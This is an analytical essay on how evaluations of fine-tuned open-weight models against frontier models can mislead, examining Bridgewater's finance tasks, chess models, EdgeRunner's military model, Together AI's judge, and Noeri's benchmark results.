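A developer can underrate a proprietary rival in the same ways. It may spend weeks finding the best prompt and temperature for its own model, then run the rival once with default settings and a parser that expects the trained model's format. The Qwen results suggest some easy checks, such as adding a worked example to the rival's prompt, raising its length limit, and reading a sample of the responses marked wrong. Identical settings may not suit both models, as the Harvey tests showed for harnesses.

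Contamination is harder to assess in a proprietary model because its training data is secret. Many developers of open-weight models also keep their data private, but outsiders can run those models directly and see how they continue half a problem. This test is less reliable through a service that offers only a chat interface. The direction of the error is also less predictable, because the two models had different original training. Contamination understates the fine-tuned model's advantage if only the proprietary model was trained on the test problems, and overstates it if only the fine-tuned model was.

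The 15-point correction to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score can't simply be subtracted from a lead over a frontier model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not learned to follow instructions and often failed to finish an answer, which is much less common in a finished commercial product. Even among the small models, Prabhudesai and colleagues' MATH-500 baselines for four instruction-tuned Qwen versions were within three points of the standard ones.

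A fair test also shows less about the effect of training when the comparison is with a proprietary model. If a fine-tuned model beats its own base model under equal conditions, on problems neither has seen, the improvement came from the training or from chance. A frontier model differs from the fine-tuned one in size, data and everything else about how its developer built it, so if the fine-tuned model beats it, the reason could as easily be a strong base model as the fine-tuning.

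## Financial documents: when the right answer is one firm's judgement

In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater reported that an open-weight model it had fine-tuned sorted financial documents more accurately than any frontier model it tested. The tuned model averaged 84.7% over six tasks, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best frontier model. Bridgewater's own investors decided which answers were right. GPT-5.5 scored 48.5% when given only a description of the tasks, so the investors' written instructions closed most of its gap with the tuned model. The remaining 6.5 points may reflect knowledge of one firm's conventions as much as better financial judgement.

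### What the models had to do

Bridgewater's AI group, AIA Labs, worked with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Bridgewater trained the model on Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines sells. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from the companies' own evaluation and that both companies have a commercial interest in them.

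Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, took the tasks from investors' daily reading:

- Decide whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional.
- Decide whether a central bank document signals the direction of future interest rates.
- Decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question.
- Decide whether a research document is all boilerplate (text that recurs from issue to issue) or also has new analysis, and find the last page of that analysis.
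- Find where the boilerplate begins in a document.
- Find where the boilerplate begins in an email.

Investors find these decisions easy but have trouble explaining them. In one example, they marked an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China as relevant. Su and colleagues explain that readers were unlikely to take the Greenland claim seriously in that context. An investor in Danish government bonds might have marked the Greenland article as relevant.

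### Labels and training

The first labels came from outside vendors whose staff were not investors. Models trained on them did badly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that many of the labels were wrong. To save the investors' time, the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels and had it label the same documents again. Investors then rechecked only the documents where the model's label differed from the vendor's.

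This method is better at catching isolated mistakes than consistent ones. If the vendors had marked every small share offering as relevant, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen those labels. Automatic checks can also miss many errors. In a later project involving the same lab, *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model and human experts looked for errors in a set of database questions. The language model's warnings were usually right, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that the experts flagged.

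Bridgewater AIA Labs' own version of the article, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, reports that the researchers used this method to clean the training data and ran the final evaluation on a held-out set. It doesn't give the size of that set or explain how they divided the documents. Research reports and newsletters come in series, so if one issue was in the training set and the next in the test set, the tuned model had already been trained on nearly the same boilerplate, which would help it on at least three of the six tasks. Splitting the documents by publisher or date would make this less likely.

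Bridgewater trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning. A standard version of the method improved the model a lot but left it short of 80%, the accuracy investors wanted before they would trust it in their daily work. Three changes took it past that threshold.

The researchers first trained the model on one task at a time, in rotation, which gave 12.1% better accuracy than mixing the tasks together. They also used a technique called CISPO, which raised accuracy by 10.1%. Attempts come from a slightly older version of the model, so the training method weights each one by how much more or less probable the current version makes it. CISPO caps those weights so that a few unusual attempts can't dominate the model's updates.

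The last change penalised the model for drifting too far from a teacher, which was an earlier version of itself. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher if its accuracy on a validation set had reached a new high. This gave a 3.1% improvement over keeping the untrained model as the teacher throughout. Bridgewater measured each improvement against a different alternative, so the three figures can't be added together.

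### How much the instructions were worth

Su and colleagues tested the frontier models with a prompt that only stated each task, and then with instructions written by Bridgewater's experts:

| | Bare description | Expert instructions | Tuned model's lead over bare description | Tuned model's lead over expert instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% | 36.2 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% | 39.1 | 6.7 |
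| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% | 37.5 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% | 34.6 | 10.4 |

For GPT-5.5, better instructions account for 29.7 of the 36.2 points between the bare prompt and the tuned model, or 82%. If we compare the best frontier score under each prompt instead, they account for 28.1 of 34.6 points, or 81%. A developer who tested only the bare prompt could therefore have reported a lead more than five times the 6.5 points that remain with better instructions. Bridgewater deserves credit for basing its headline result on the stronger baseline.

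The headline claim that the tuned model makes 29.8% fewer mistakes is the same 6.5-point lead, expressed as a share of GPT-5.5's 21.8% error rate with the expert instructions. On 1,000 documents, GPT-5.5 would make about 515 errors with the bare prompt and 218 with the expert instructions, and the tuned model would make 153.

The instructions also changed the ranking of the frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the five with the bare prompt and the worst with the expert prompt, while Opus 4.8 rose from last place to within 0.2 points of first. One set of instructions may suit some models better than others, as Harvey found with harnesses.

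Part of the improvement came from redefining the task. An article about a small company's share offering is financial news, but it is of little interest to Bridgewater, which invests based on broad economic trends. The experts therefore asked the models to sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. The frontier models probably made most of their early errors because nobody had told them what Bridgewater wanted, since they did far better once they were told.

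### Instructions without examples

The tuned model learned from a training set of labelled documents. Bridgewater says the frontier models' prompts included instructions and redefined tasks, but doesn't mention labelled examples.

The researchers also tried automatic prompt optimisation, in which software searches for a better prompt, and saw no further gain. They don't name the method, and methods differ in whether they can add solved examples to the prompt. Of the six compared on chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), five can, and the sixth only rewrites the instructions.

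Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one method. A method that only adds examples raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. These models started from a one-sentence instruction, so they had more room to improve than models given Bridgewater's expert prompt. Still, results vary so much by model and method that one failed attempt doesn't show that examples would have been useless.

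A closer comparison would give GPT-5.5 the expert instructions and the labelled documents most similar to the one it is judging. Putting examples in the prompt may be the best a customer can do with a proprietary model, because many developers of such models have stopped offering fine-tuning, as Rosenblat (2026) notes in *When Smaller Models Win*.

### What the last 6.5 points could be

The 6.5-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was small. If the documents are independent, about 270 would be enough to make a lead of that size statistically significant.

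But the lead could come from only one or two tasks. Each task counts for a sixth of the average, so a 39-point lead on one task and ties on the other five would produce the same 6.5 points. The tasks that require finding where boilerplate begins are likely sources because they require an exact match. Suppose an email ends with "Best regards", a name and a legal disclaimer. A model that marks the disclaimer as the start of the boilerplate gets no credit if Bridgewater's labels mark "Best regards" as the start. Accepting any answer within a few lines of the label would show how much of the lead comes from such choices.

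GPT-5.5 may also have made some of its remaining errors because it didn't follow its instructions. Zhu and colleagues found this problem with database queries, where the test supplies written definitions. One question defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of exactly zero, but the model searched for values below five. In 24.2% of the failures they examined, the model had ignored information it was given. Training can correct this without teaching the model anything new about finance.

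Another explanation, from Su and colleagues, is that training on examples can convey what experts can't put into words and so can't include in a prompt. That is plausible, but what investors can't put into words may include habits peculiar to the firm as well as real insight.

The frontier models' slow progress doesn't establish the cause of the remaining errors either. With expert instructions, Opus 4.8 scored only 0.8 points higher than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4. If most of the remaining errors were about Bridgewater's conventions, general improvements would help little, because a more capable model would still lack that information. But inconsistent labels would also hold scores down, and these models came out within four months of each other, with much stronger ones released by their developers since.

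Bridgewater doesn't report how often two of its investors agree on a document, so it is hard to know what a perfect model would score. Suppose that all the tasks are yes-or-no questions and that 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a would then score 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), and a perfect model would score 90%. The tuned model's 84.7% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 93%, and GPT-5.5's 78.2% to about 85%. The true lead would be about 8 points instead of the measured 6.5, because random label errors shrink the measured lead.

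Consistent quirks have the opposite effect. If the investor who labelled most of the articles always rejected those about cryptocurrencies, the tuned model could learn this habit from the training set, while GPT-5.5 could pick it up only if someone wrote it into the prompt. The tuned model would gain points for matching one person's preference, even if other investors at the firm disagreed.

**Another firm's labels.** The best way to separate general judgement from local convention would be to have investors at a second firm label the same documents. Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, on which the two firms agree 850 times:

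| | Tuned model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the firms agree (850) | 727 | 707 |
| Answers matching Bridgewater where they disagree (150) | 120 | 75 |
| Score with Bridgewater's labels | 84.7% | 78.2% |
| Score with the second firm's labels | 75.7% | 78.2% |

The tuned model leads by 6.5 points when scored against Bridgewater's labels but trails by 2.5 when scored against the second firm's. On the documents where the firms agree, it leads by 2.4 points, which is the best estimate here of its advantage on judgements the firms share. If a real test gave a lead close to 6.5 points on those documents, Bridgewater could fairly say that its model had better financial judgement in general.

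### When the firm's own judgement is the goal

Bridgewater can fairly reply that it wants a model that sorts documents as its own investors would. AIA Labs credits its results to "investor-taste labels" and describes custom models that "understand our context" and do well on "our tasks". A new analyst also has to learn what the firm considers interesting, and that wouldn't count as exploiting the test. For Bridgewater, 65 fewer errors per 1,000 documents is a real improvement, whether it comes from insight or from learning the firm's conventions. The tuned model also costs 13.8 times less per task, which may matter more than accuracy to a firm with so much to read.

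The test shows that frontier models struggle to reproduce labels they have never seen, and struggle much less when someone explains what the labels mean. The reply doesn't support the article's more general claims, such as that "frontier models struggle with relatively simple financial tasks". Another firm couldn't expect the same lead from Bridgewater's model and would have to collect its own labels. Bridgewater itself might need new labels and more training if its strategy changed, while a GPT-5.5 user could start by rewriting the prompt.

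A model can also match the investors' choices when those choices are poor. If the investors tend to overlook a certain kind of warning in central bank documents, the tuned model will learn to overlook it too, and its score will go up. Bridgewater doesn't report whether investors who used the model made better decisions or missed anything important.

### Tests that outsiders can check

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to turn ordinary questions into database queries, a task where others can check the answers. They and an earlier team corrected 52.8% of the items in the original test set. An expert can show that a query is wrong by pointing to the database and the question, whereas a label in the finance study is wrong only if Bridgewater's investors say so. On a single attempt, the fine-tuned model scored 91.4% on the corrected test, while frontier models scored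 in the mid-80s. Zhu and colleagues also released their data and code, so other researchers can rerun this comparison, which they can't do for the finance study.

Chess has even clearer answers, because the rules determine which moves are legal and a chess engine, a program much stronger than any human player, can usually find the best one. Rosenblat's article, which O'Reilly republished in August 2026, uses chess to argue that small specialised systems can beat large general ones. It also describes a small experiment in which a 15-million-parameter model that Rosenblat trained from scratch predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. The correct answer in that experiment is the move the human played, so a model that finds a better move is marked wrong. This makes the test closer to Bridgewater's than to an ordinary chess puzzle.

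In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-4B to find the best move in chess puzzles. The engine Stockfish solved each training puzzle, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation as if it had found the solution itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 40,000 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing Stockfish's move. Its score on 900 test puzzles rose from almost zero to 40.9% after the first stage and 48.1% after the second.

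The tuned model, C1-4B, beat seven of the nine proprietary models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Flash at 40.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25.6%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than C1-4B, at 76.7% and 75.4%. As in the finance study, the size of the lead depends on the baseline, and with a different baseline C1-4B trails by almost 29 points.

Because chess puzzles and engines are public, another researcher could test what C1-4B's score meant. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) trained a model with only 25 million parameters on chess positions and their best moves, with no explanations. It beat C1-4B's published score on new puzzles from the same 20 categories. The two puzzle samples were not identical, but the result suggests that a model can do well on these puzzles by recognising patterns, without the reasoning that C1-4B learned to write.

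Skill at a task with objective answers may not carry over to related work, either. Lesort and colleagues took prompts that had improved models' scores on chess puzzles and tried them in actual play, but the models' moves did not get significantly better.

A model can also lead on its developer's own standard while trailing on an objective one. An undated *Evaluation dashboard* compares a chess coach, fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, with frontier models on 120 positions. Each model had to recommend a move for a beginner, an intermediate player and an advanced player, and the developer's policy determined which move suited each level:

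| | Matches the developer's policy | Recommends a sound move |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base model) | 42.8% | 96.9% |
| Tuned chess coach | 89.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 100% |

The tuned coach leads by almost 28 points at following the developer's policy, but it recommended about six unsound moves in 360 attempts, while the frontier models recommended none. Following the policy may still make it the better coach, since the strongest move is not always the most useful one to show a beginner. Bridgewater could add an objective measure for at least one of its tasks by checking whether interest rates changed after the central bank documents that its model flagged.

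## A military model and a grading model: parity claims and one-point leads

Showing that two models are equally good takes as much evidence as showing that one is better. In October 2025, the defence startup EdgeRunner AI reported that EdgeRunner 20B, which it had tuned from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, matched GPT-5 on military questions. In February 2026, Together AI, which hosts and tunes open-weight models for customers, reported that a tuned judge model beat GPT-5.2 by one percentage point. EdgeRunner's results support a modest version of its claim. Together AI's lead is three answers out of 297, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

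### How EdgeRunner built its tests

EdgeRunner 20B can run on a laptop without a network connection, so soldiers could use it where a cloud model is out of reach. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, describe training it on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers from short passages, and a third approved, corrected or discarded them. The company also made four tests:

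| | Questions | Who wrote and checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | AI-assisted, checked by three US Army officers |
| Combat medic | 446 | AI-assisted, checked by three US Army officers |
| Cyber operations | 142 | a former US Army cyber expert, without AI |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted, checked by three US Army officers |

The AI-assisted tests came from the same process as the training data, though with different prompts. The researchers removed the identical and nearly identical questions they found, but a training question and a test question could still cover the same fact from the same manual in different words. FitzGerald and colleagues say they aimed to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning, so the model may have done well on these tests partly because it had studied the answers. That knowledge is useful to a soldier who works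 from the same manuals. The cyber test is more independent but is also the smallest.

The test gave neither model any documents or special instructions, so both had to answer from memory, although EdgeRunner's product can look things up in a user's documents. The test therefore doesn't show how GPT-5 would do if it had the manuals. The main comparison also leaves out the untuned gpt-oss-20b, which a soldier without a network could also run.

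A judge model, Atla Selene 1, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect. Partly correct answers earned some credit, so an answer with the right drug but the wrong dose might have scored above zero.

### Three wins, two losses and seven ties

The company keeps the absolute scores secret and publishes error rates relative to GPT-5's at medium reasoning effort. Converted to compare the two models at the same effort, they show how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5:

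| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | −5% | −27% | −35% (significant) |
| Combat medic | −8% | +32% | +69% (significant) |
| Cyber operations | +24% | +39% | −9% |
| General military knowledge | +5% (significant) | −5% (significant) | −5% (significant) |

EdgeRunner AI's press release, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks While Running Locally* (2025), opens by claiming that the model matches GPT-5 on all four tests. The paper's abstract lists the two significant losses as exceptions, but says the model otherwise matches or exceeds GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance", which treats seven ties as proof of equality.

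A tie means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and small tests miss most differences. On a ten-question test, almost any two models would tie. All three comparisons on the 5,000-question test found significant differences, compared with two of the nine on the smaller tests.

On the combat medic test, GPT-5's errors fell with each increase in reasoning effort, while EdgeRunner's rose. At medium effort, EdgeRunner made 32% more errors than GPT-5, with a p-value of 0.082, which counts as a tie. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) Given its 69% deficit at high effort, EdgeRunner was probably worse at medium effort too. The significant win on combat arms is also doubtful, because its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for twelve comparisons.

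### How to test for equality

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter to the user, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new model is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. If each test allows a 5% risk of error, the models pass when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions. A buyer who only cares whether the new model is worse needs only the first test, called a non-inferiority test.

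The published p-values allow a rough estimate of the confidence interval. On the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors, with a p-value of 0.420. That p-value corresponds to a difference of 0.81 standard errors, so one standard error is about 49% and the 90% interval runs from 41% fewer errors to 119% more.

The published standard errors also limit how high GPT-5's secret error rate can be, because scores between 0 and 1 can only vary so much around a given average. If r is the standard error divided by the error rate and n is the number of questions, the error rate is at most 1/(1 + nr²). For the cyber test, r is 0.414 and n is 142, which gives 4%, or fewer than six questions. The same calculations for all four tests at medium effort give:

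| | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | 90% interval | GPT-5's error rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | −27% | −54% to 0% | 18% |
| Combat medic | +32% | +2% to +62% | 6% |
| Cyber operations | +39% | −41% to +119% | 4% |
| General military knowledge | −5% | −8% to −2% | 40% |

If the margin for parity is 10% more or fewer errors, only the general knowledge test shows parity. EdgeRunner's win on that test is statistically significant but too small to matter by this standard.

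With a margin of five extra errors per 100 questions, EdgeRunner would pass a non-inferiority test on all four sets at medium effort. The top of the cyber interval is 119% of an error rate of at most 4%, which is fewer than five extra errors per 100, and the top for combat medic is about three and a half. This is the best case for the company's claim, and it is stronger than the ties suggest. Whether five extra errors per 100 is acceptable depends on the work, and it may well be too many for treating casualties. A real test would have to set the margin before anyone saw the results.

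### Effects on general ability

FitzGerald and colleagues also tested whether military training had harmed the model's general abilities by comparing it with gpt-oss-20b on six public benchmarks at three levels of reasoning effort. (One caption gives GPT-5 as the baseline, but the zero values belong to gpt-oss-20b.) The only significant change was on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where the tuned model made 29% more errors at low effort. One significant result in 18 comparisons is about what chance would produce.

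The directions of the changes are better evidence than the ties. The tuned model made more errors in nine comparisons, fewer in eight and the same number in one, which doesn't suggest a broad decline. It could still be considerably worse on a single benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it made 28% more errors at medium effort, and the 95% interval extends to 72% more.

### Did GPT-5 lose points by refusing?

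The researchers don't say how they treated refusals, but their judge could only choose between correct, partly correct and incorrect, so a refusal probably counted as an error. GPT-5 can't have refused many medic or cyber questions, since its total error rates were at most 6% and 4%. It could have refused more of the general knowledge questions. EdgeRunner's lead on that test at medium effort is at most about two points, so refusals could account for all of it if GPT-5 refused 4% more of the questions than EdgeRunner did.

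But EdgeRunner may refuse just as often. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested models on 221 realistic questions that Army veterans wrote to provoke refusals. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7%, its base model gpt-oss-20b 97.0% and GPT-5.2 95.2%. GPT-5 was not tested, but the smaller GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7%. Military training evidently had little effect on the base model's refusal rate, so counting refusals as errors probably gave neither side much of an advantage. The choice of rival could matter more, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 33.5% of these questions, though it returned a blank response to another 12.8%.

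A military buyer may well want refusals to count as failures. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the Defense Department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". But a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and some requests should be refused. Testers could report refusals separately, as Tu and colleagues propose for unanswered questions, and compare accuracy only on the questions that both models answered. Scoring each model on only the questions it answered would be misleading, because a model could raise its score by refusing the hard ones.

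### Together AI's three answers

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) describes an attempt to train a better judge of other models' answers. The company used RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which each item has a user's question, a good response and at least three worse ones. It put 1,498 items in a training set and 297 in a test set, with no overlap and the same mix of categories in each.

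Together AI made 5,407 pairs of responses from the training items, with one response in each pair preferred and the other rejected. It tuned gpt-oss-120b on them by direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected one. The model practised answering questions rather than comparing answers, but the company expected this to improve its judgement too.

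In the test, each judge chose between a good response and a worse one. Together AI's *LLM evaluations*, the documentation for the software, explains that the judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped. If the two verdicts differ, the software records a tie. Ties earned nothing in the reported accuracy. Before any tuning, the judges scored:

| | Right | Wrong | Tied | Reported accuracy | Accuracy with half credit for ties |
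|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 172 | 57 | 68 | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 149 | 54 | 94 | 50.2% | 66.0% |

Tuning raised gpt-oss-120b to 62.63%, or 186 right answers, three more than GPT-5.2. It lowered Qwen3-235B from 186 to 182. The tuned gpt-oss-120b therefore only matched the original Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Together AI could have used without any training.

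The standard error of a 62.63% score on 297 items is 2.8 points, almost three times the lead. Item-by-item results could not make the lead significant either. At best, the tuned model got three items right that GPT-5.2 missed, and the two matched on all the others. If the models were equally good, one of them would win all three such items a quarter of the time. As a rough rule, a lead's standard error is close to that of a single score, so a one-point lead would need almost 9,000 items to be significant, far more than the 1,865 in RewardBench 2.

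The tuned model answered 14 more questions correctly than the model it was tuned from, a gain of 4.7 points. That is about 1.7 standard errors, so the training may have helped, but confirming that would take a larger test.

### What the ties and categories hide

GPT-5.2 made the fewest consistent mistakes of the four judges and had more ties than Qwen3-235B. If a judge's verdict changes with the order of the pair, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so giving half credit approximates the accuracy it would have if it saw each pair once, in random order. Under this looser scoring rule, GPT-5.2 leads untuned Qwen3-235B by about three points instead of trailing by one.

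The tuned gpt-oss-120b might also fall behind GPT-5.2, which scores 73.6% with half credit for ties. On the same measure, the tuned model would score 71.7% if its 14 extra right answers all came from pairs it had previously tied, and 74.1% if they all came from pairs it had previously got wrong. Which model is the better judge therefore depends on whether the user can run every comparison twice and discard the ties.

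The category results raise a more serious doubt. Crawford (2026), in *Open-Source AI Judges Beat GPT-5.2*, reports that the tuned model led GPT-5.2 by 10.3 points on mathematics and 6.3 on Focus, a category that tests whether a response addresses the question. If the test was split proportionally, it had about 29 mathematics items and 79 Focus items, so these leads are about three and five answers. Since the overall lead is only three answers, GPT-5.2 must have been about two ahead in the other categories combined, including mathematics.

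Focus is also where the test looks least reliable. Together AI's judges averaged 10.1% on it, less than the 25% that random guessing would give under this scoring. The company attributes the low scores to quality being subjective. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that leading models scored 80% to 98% on Focus when picking the best of four responses.

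One possible explanation is that Together AI's judges were not given the user's question. Malik and colleagues made the rejected Focus responses by having models answer a slightly altered question, so those responses can look as good as the right one to a judge without the original. The judge prompt in Together AI's post mentions the user's question but has no slot for inserting it, and the company's documentation describes such slots as the way to bring data into a prompt. The judges' scores also fit this explanation. They averaged only 32.5% on following precise instructions but scored high on safety and factual accuracy, which are easier to judge from the responses alone. The software may have supplied the question another way, which anyone with the code and data could check.

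Together AI also describes the labels as human preferences, which is only partly right. Malik and colleagues relied on agreement between two language models to decide which responses were factually accurate, and used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions. People checked the mathematics and safety items, but for Focus they verified the method rather than each item. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

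### What GPT-5.2 could have gained

GPT-5.2 received the same general prompt as the open models, with no worked examples and no tuning. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, show how much a proprietary judge can improve without training. They tested its successor, GPT-5.4, in the benchmark's original format, in which a judge rates four responses from 1 to 10 and has to give the right one the highest score:

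| | Accuracy | Cost compared with the standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One added sentence on what matters in the category | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight ratings | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Both | 83.6% | 5.3 |

Much of the gain came from breaking ties, which also counted as wrong here and fell from 20.4% of items to 3.2%. The total gain of 11.9 points is more than twice what tuning added to gpt-oss-120b, though the formats differ and GPT-5.2 might have gained less. Lail and Markham also switched off the model's reasoning, and leaving it on might have brought some of the same improvement.

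An open judge could also average its ratings, at much lower cost. Together AI charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, compared with $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2. Similar accuracy at a much lower price would have been a better claim than higher accuracy, but it would also need an equivalence test. The 90% interval for the tuned model's lead is about −3.6 to +5.6 points, so the result would support equivalence within six points but not within three.

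### Writing a test or splitting a public one

EdgeRunner's design suits a claim about its own customers' needs. Serving and former soldiers know what soldiers ask, and the secret questions are unlikely to have leaked into GPT-5's training. But outsiders can't check the reference answers, just as they can't check Bridgewater's private labels. EdgeRunner does invite US military members and civil servants to request an audit. Publishing the absolute scores would let everyone else judge whether a difference in errors matters. More medic and cyber questions written without AI would show how much EdgeRunner's performance depends on the similarity between its training and test questions.

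Together AI's experiment can support a claim about how much tuning helps on RewardBench 2, and others can rerun it because the benchmark and code are public. But the training and test items come from the same benchmark and share its labelling methods, so the experiment can't show that the tuned judge would be better on a customer's own data.

The company also used five times as many items for training as for testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 items for development and 1,263 for testing, and averages three runs. Testing on 1,263 items would cut the standard error from 2.8 points to 1.4. Together AI could have kept its large training set and still tested on every item by dividing the 1,795 items into six parts and training six times, each time testing on the part left out. The standard error would then be about 1.1 points. Each training run for gpt-oss-120b took an hour and a half.

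## One specialist system on eight benchmarks

In November 2026, the startup Noeri published results for specialist AI systems it had built from open-weight models, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The systems beat both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on five of eight benchmarks and roughly matched the better of the two on the other three. The three largest leads were on benchmarks that count only fully completed tasks. Because Noeri used the same method throughout, these gaps are easier to compare with each other than gaps reported by different companies.

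### The eight results

Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes an automated loop that starts with an open-weight model and adapts the data, the harness and the model to one kind of work. For each benchmark, the table gives the best Noeri score and the best score from either rival, with standard errors in brackets. Most scores are averages of three runs.

| | Metric | Noeri | Best rival | Lead, in points |
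|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB (law) | full-pass rate | 40.5% (2.9) | Opus, 18.5% (2.8) | 22.0 (4.0) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business systems) | full-pass rate | 50.4% (3.8) | Opus, 35.8% (3.8) | 14.6 (5.4) |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | full-pass rate | 67.8% (3.5) | Opus, 56.0% (3.7) | 11.8 (5.1) |
| PRBench (finance and law) | score | 66.0% (1.1) | Opus, 55.4% (1.2) | 10.6 (1.6) |
| HealthBench Professional | score, adjusted for length | 66.1% (2.4) | Sol, 61.0% (2.6) | 5.1 (3.5) |
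| MLCR (medical records) | pass rate | 79.9% (3.6) | Opus, 79.9% (3.7) | 0.0 (5.2) |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | outcome score | 75.7% (5.4) | Sol, 75.8% (5.8) | −0.1 (7.9) |
| LabBench2 (biology research) | score | 80.0% (2.7) | Sol, 81.4% (2.7) | −1.4 (3.8) |

The standard errors of the leads are probably too large, because they ignore that both systems attempted the same tasks. Even so, chance can't explain the first four leads, although the true lead on AutomationBench could be as small as 2 points. The HealthBench lead could be due to chance. On DrugDiscoveryBench, a true difference of ten points in either direction would fit the data, so the near-identical scores are weak evidence that the systems are equally good.

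The AutomationBench lead also depends on a different base model. Noeri scored 67.8% with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while its best system based on DeepSeek scored 57.5%, 1.5 points ahead of Opus. If only the DeepSeek systems were counted, PRBench would have the third-largest lead, and the link between strict scoring and large leads would be weaker.

### How much came from adaptation

For PRBench, Noeri also shows the untuned models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.7% at its highest effort setting, so adaptation added 17.3 points. Before adaptation, the model was 6.7 points behind Opus but 8.5 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 40.2%. About a third of Noeri's 25.8-point lead over Sol therefore came from the choice of base model.

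The 66.0% system also cost more to run, at 13.1 cents per task, about seven times the untuned model's 1.8 cents. A cheaper Noeri system achieved half of the gain, scoring 57.4% at 2.1 cents per task.

Harvey's legal model Tenet gained only 0.8 points on PRBench's hard questions after months of training on other legal tasks. Noeri gained much more, though it started from a different model and its results cover a different selection of questions. The difference suggests that much of Noeri's gain came from adapting to this test, for example by learning which answers score well under its grading criteria.

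Noeri's main charts for the other seven benchmarks show only the finished systems and the two rivals. The base model's starting position probably varied a lot across these benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the model scored 74.2% on a software benchmark and Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0%. But in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work that requires 95% of the available marks to pass, a later release of the same model passed 1.2% of attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%.

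### Why the strict tests have the largest leads

As the earlier LAB results showed, strict scoring magnifies small differences between systems that already do most of the work correctly. It also shrinks differences between weak systems. If a task has five independent checks, raising the chance of passing each one from 40% to 50% increases the share of tasks that pass all five by only 2 points, while raising it from 85% to 95% increases that share by 33 points.

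The magnifying effect could explain much of the lead on LAB, where an advantage of a few points on individual criteria could produce a 22-point lead in completed tasks.

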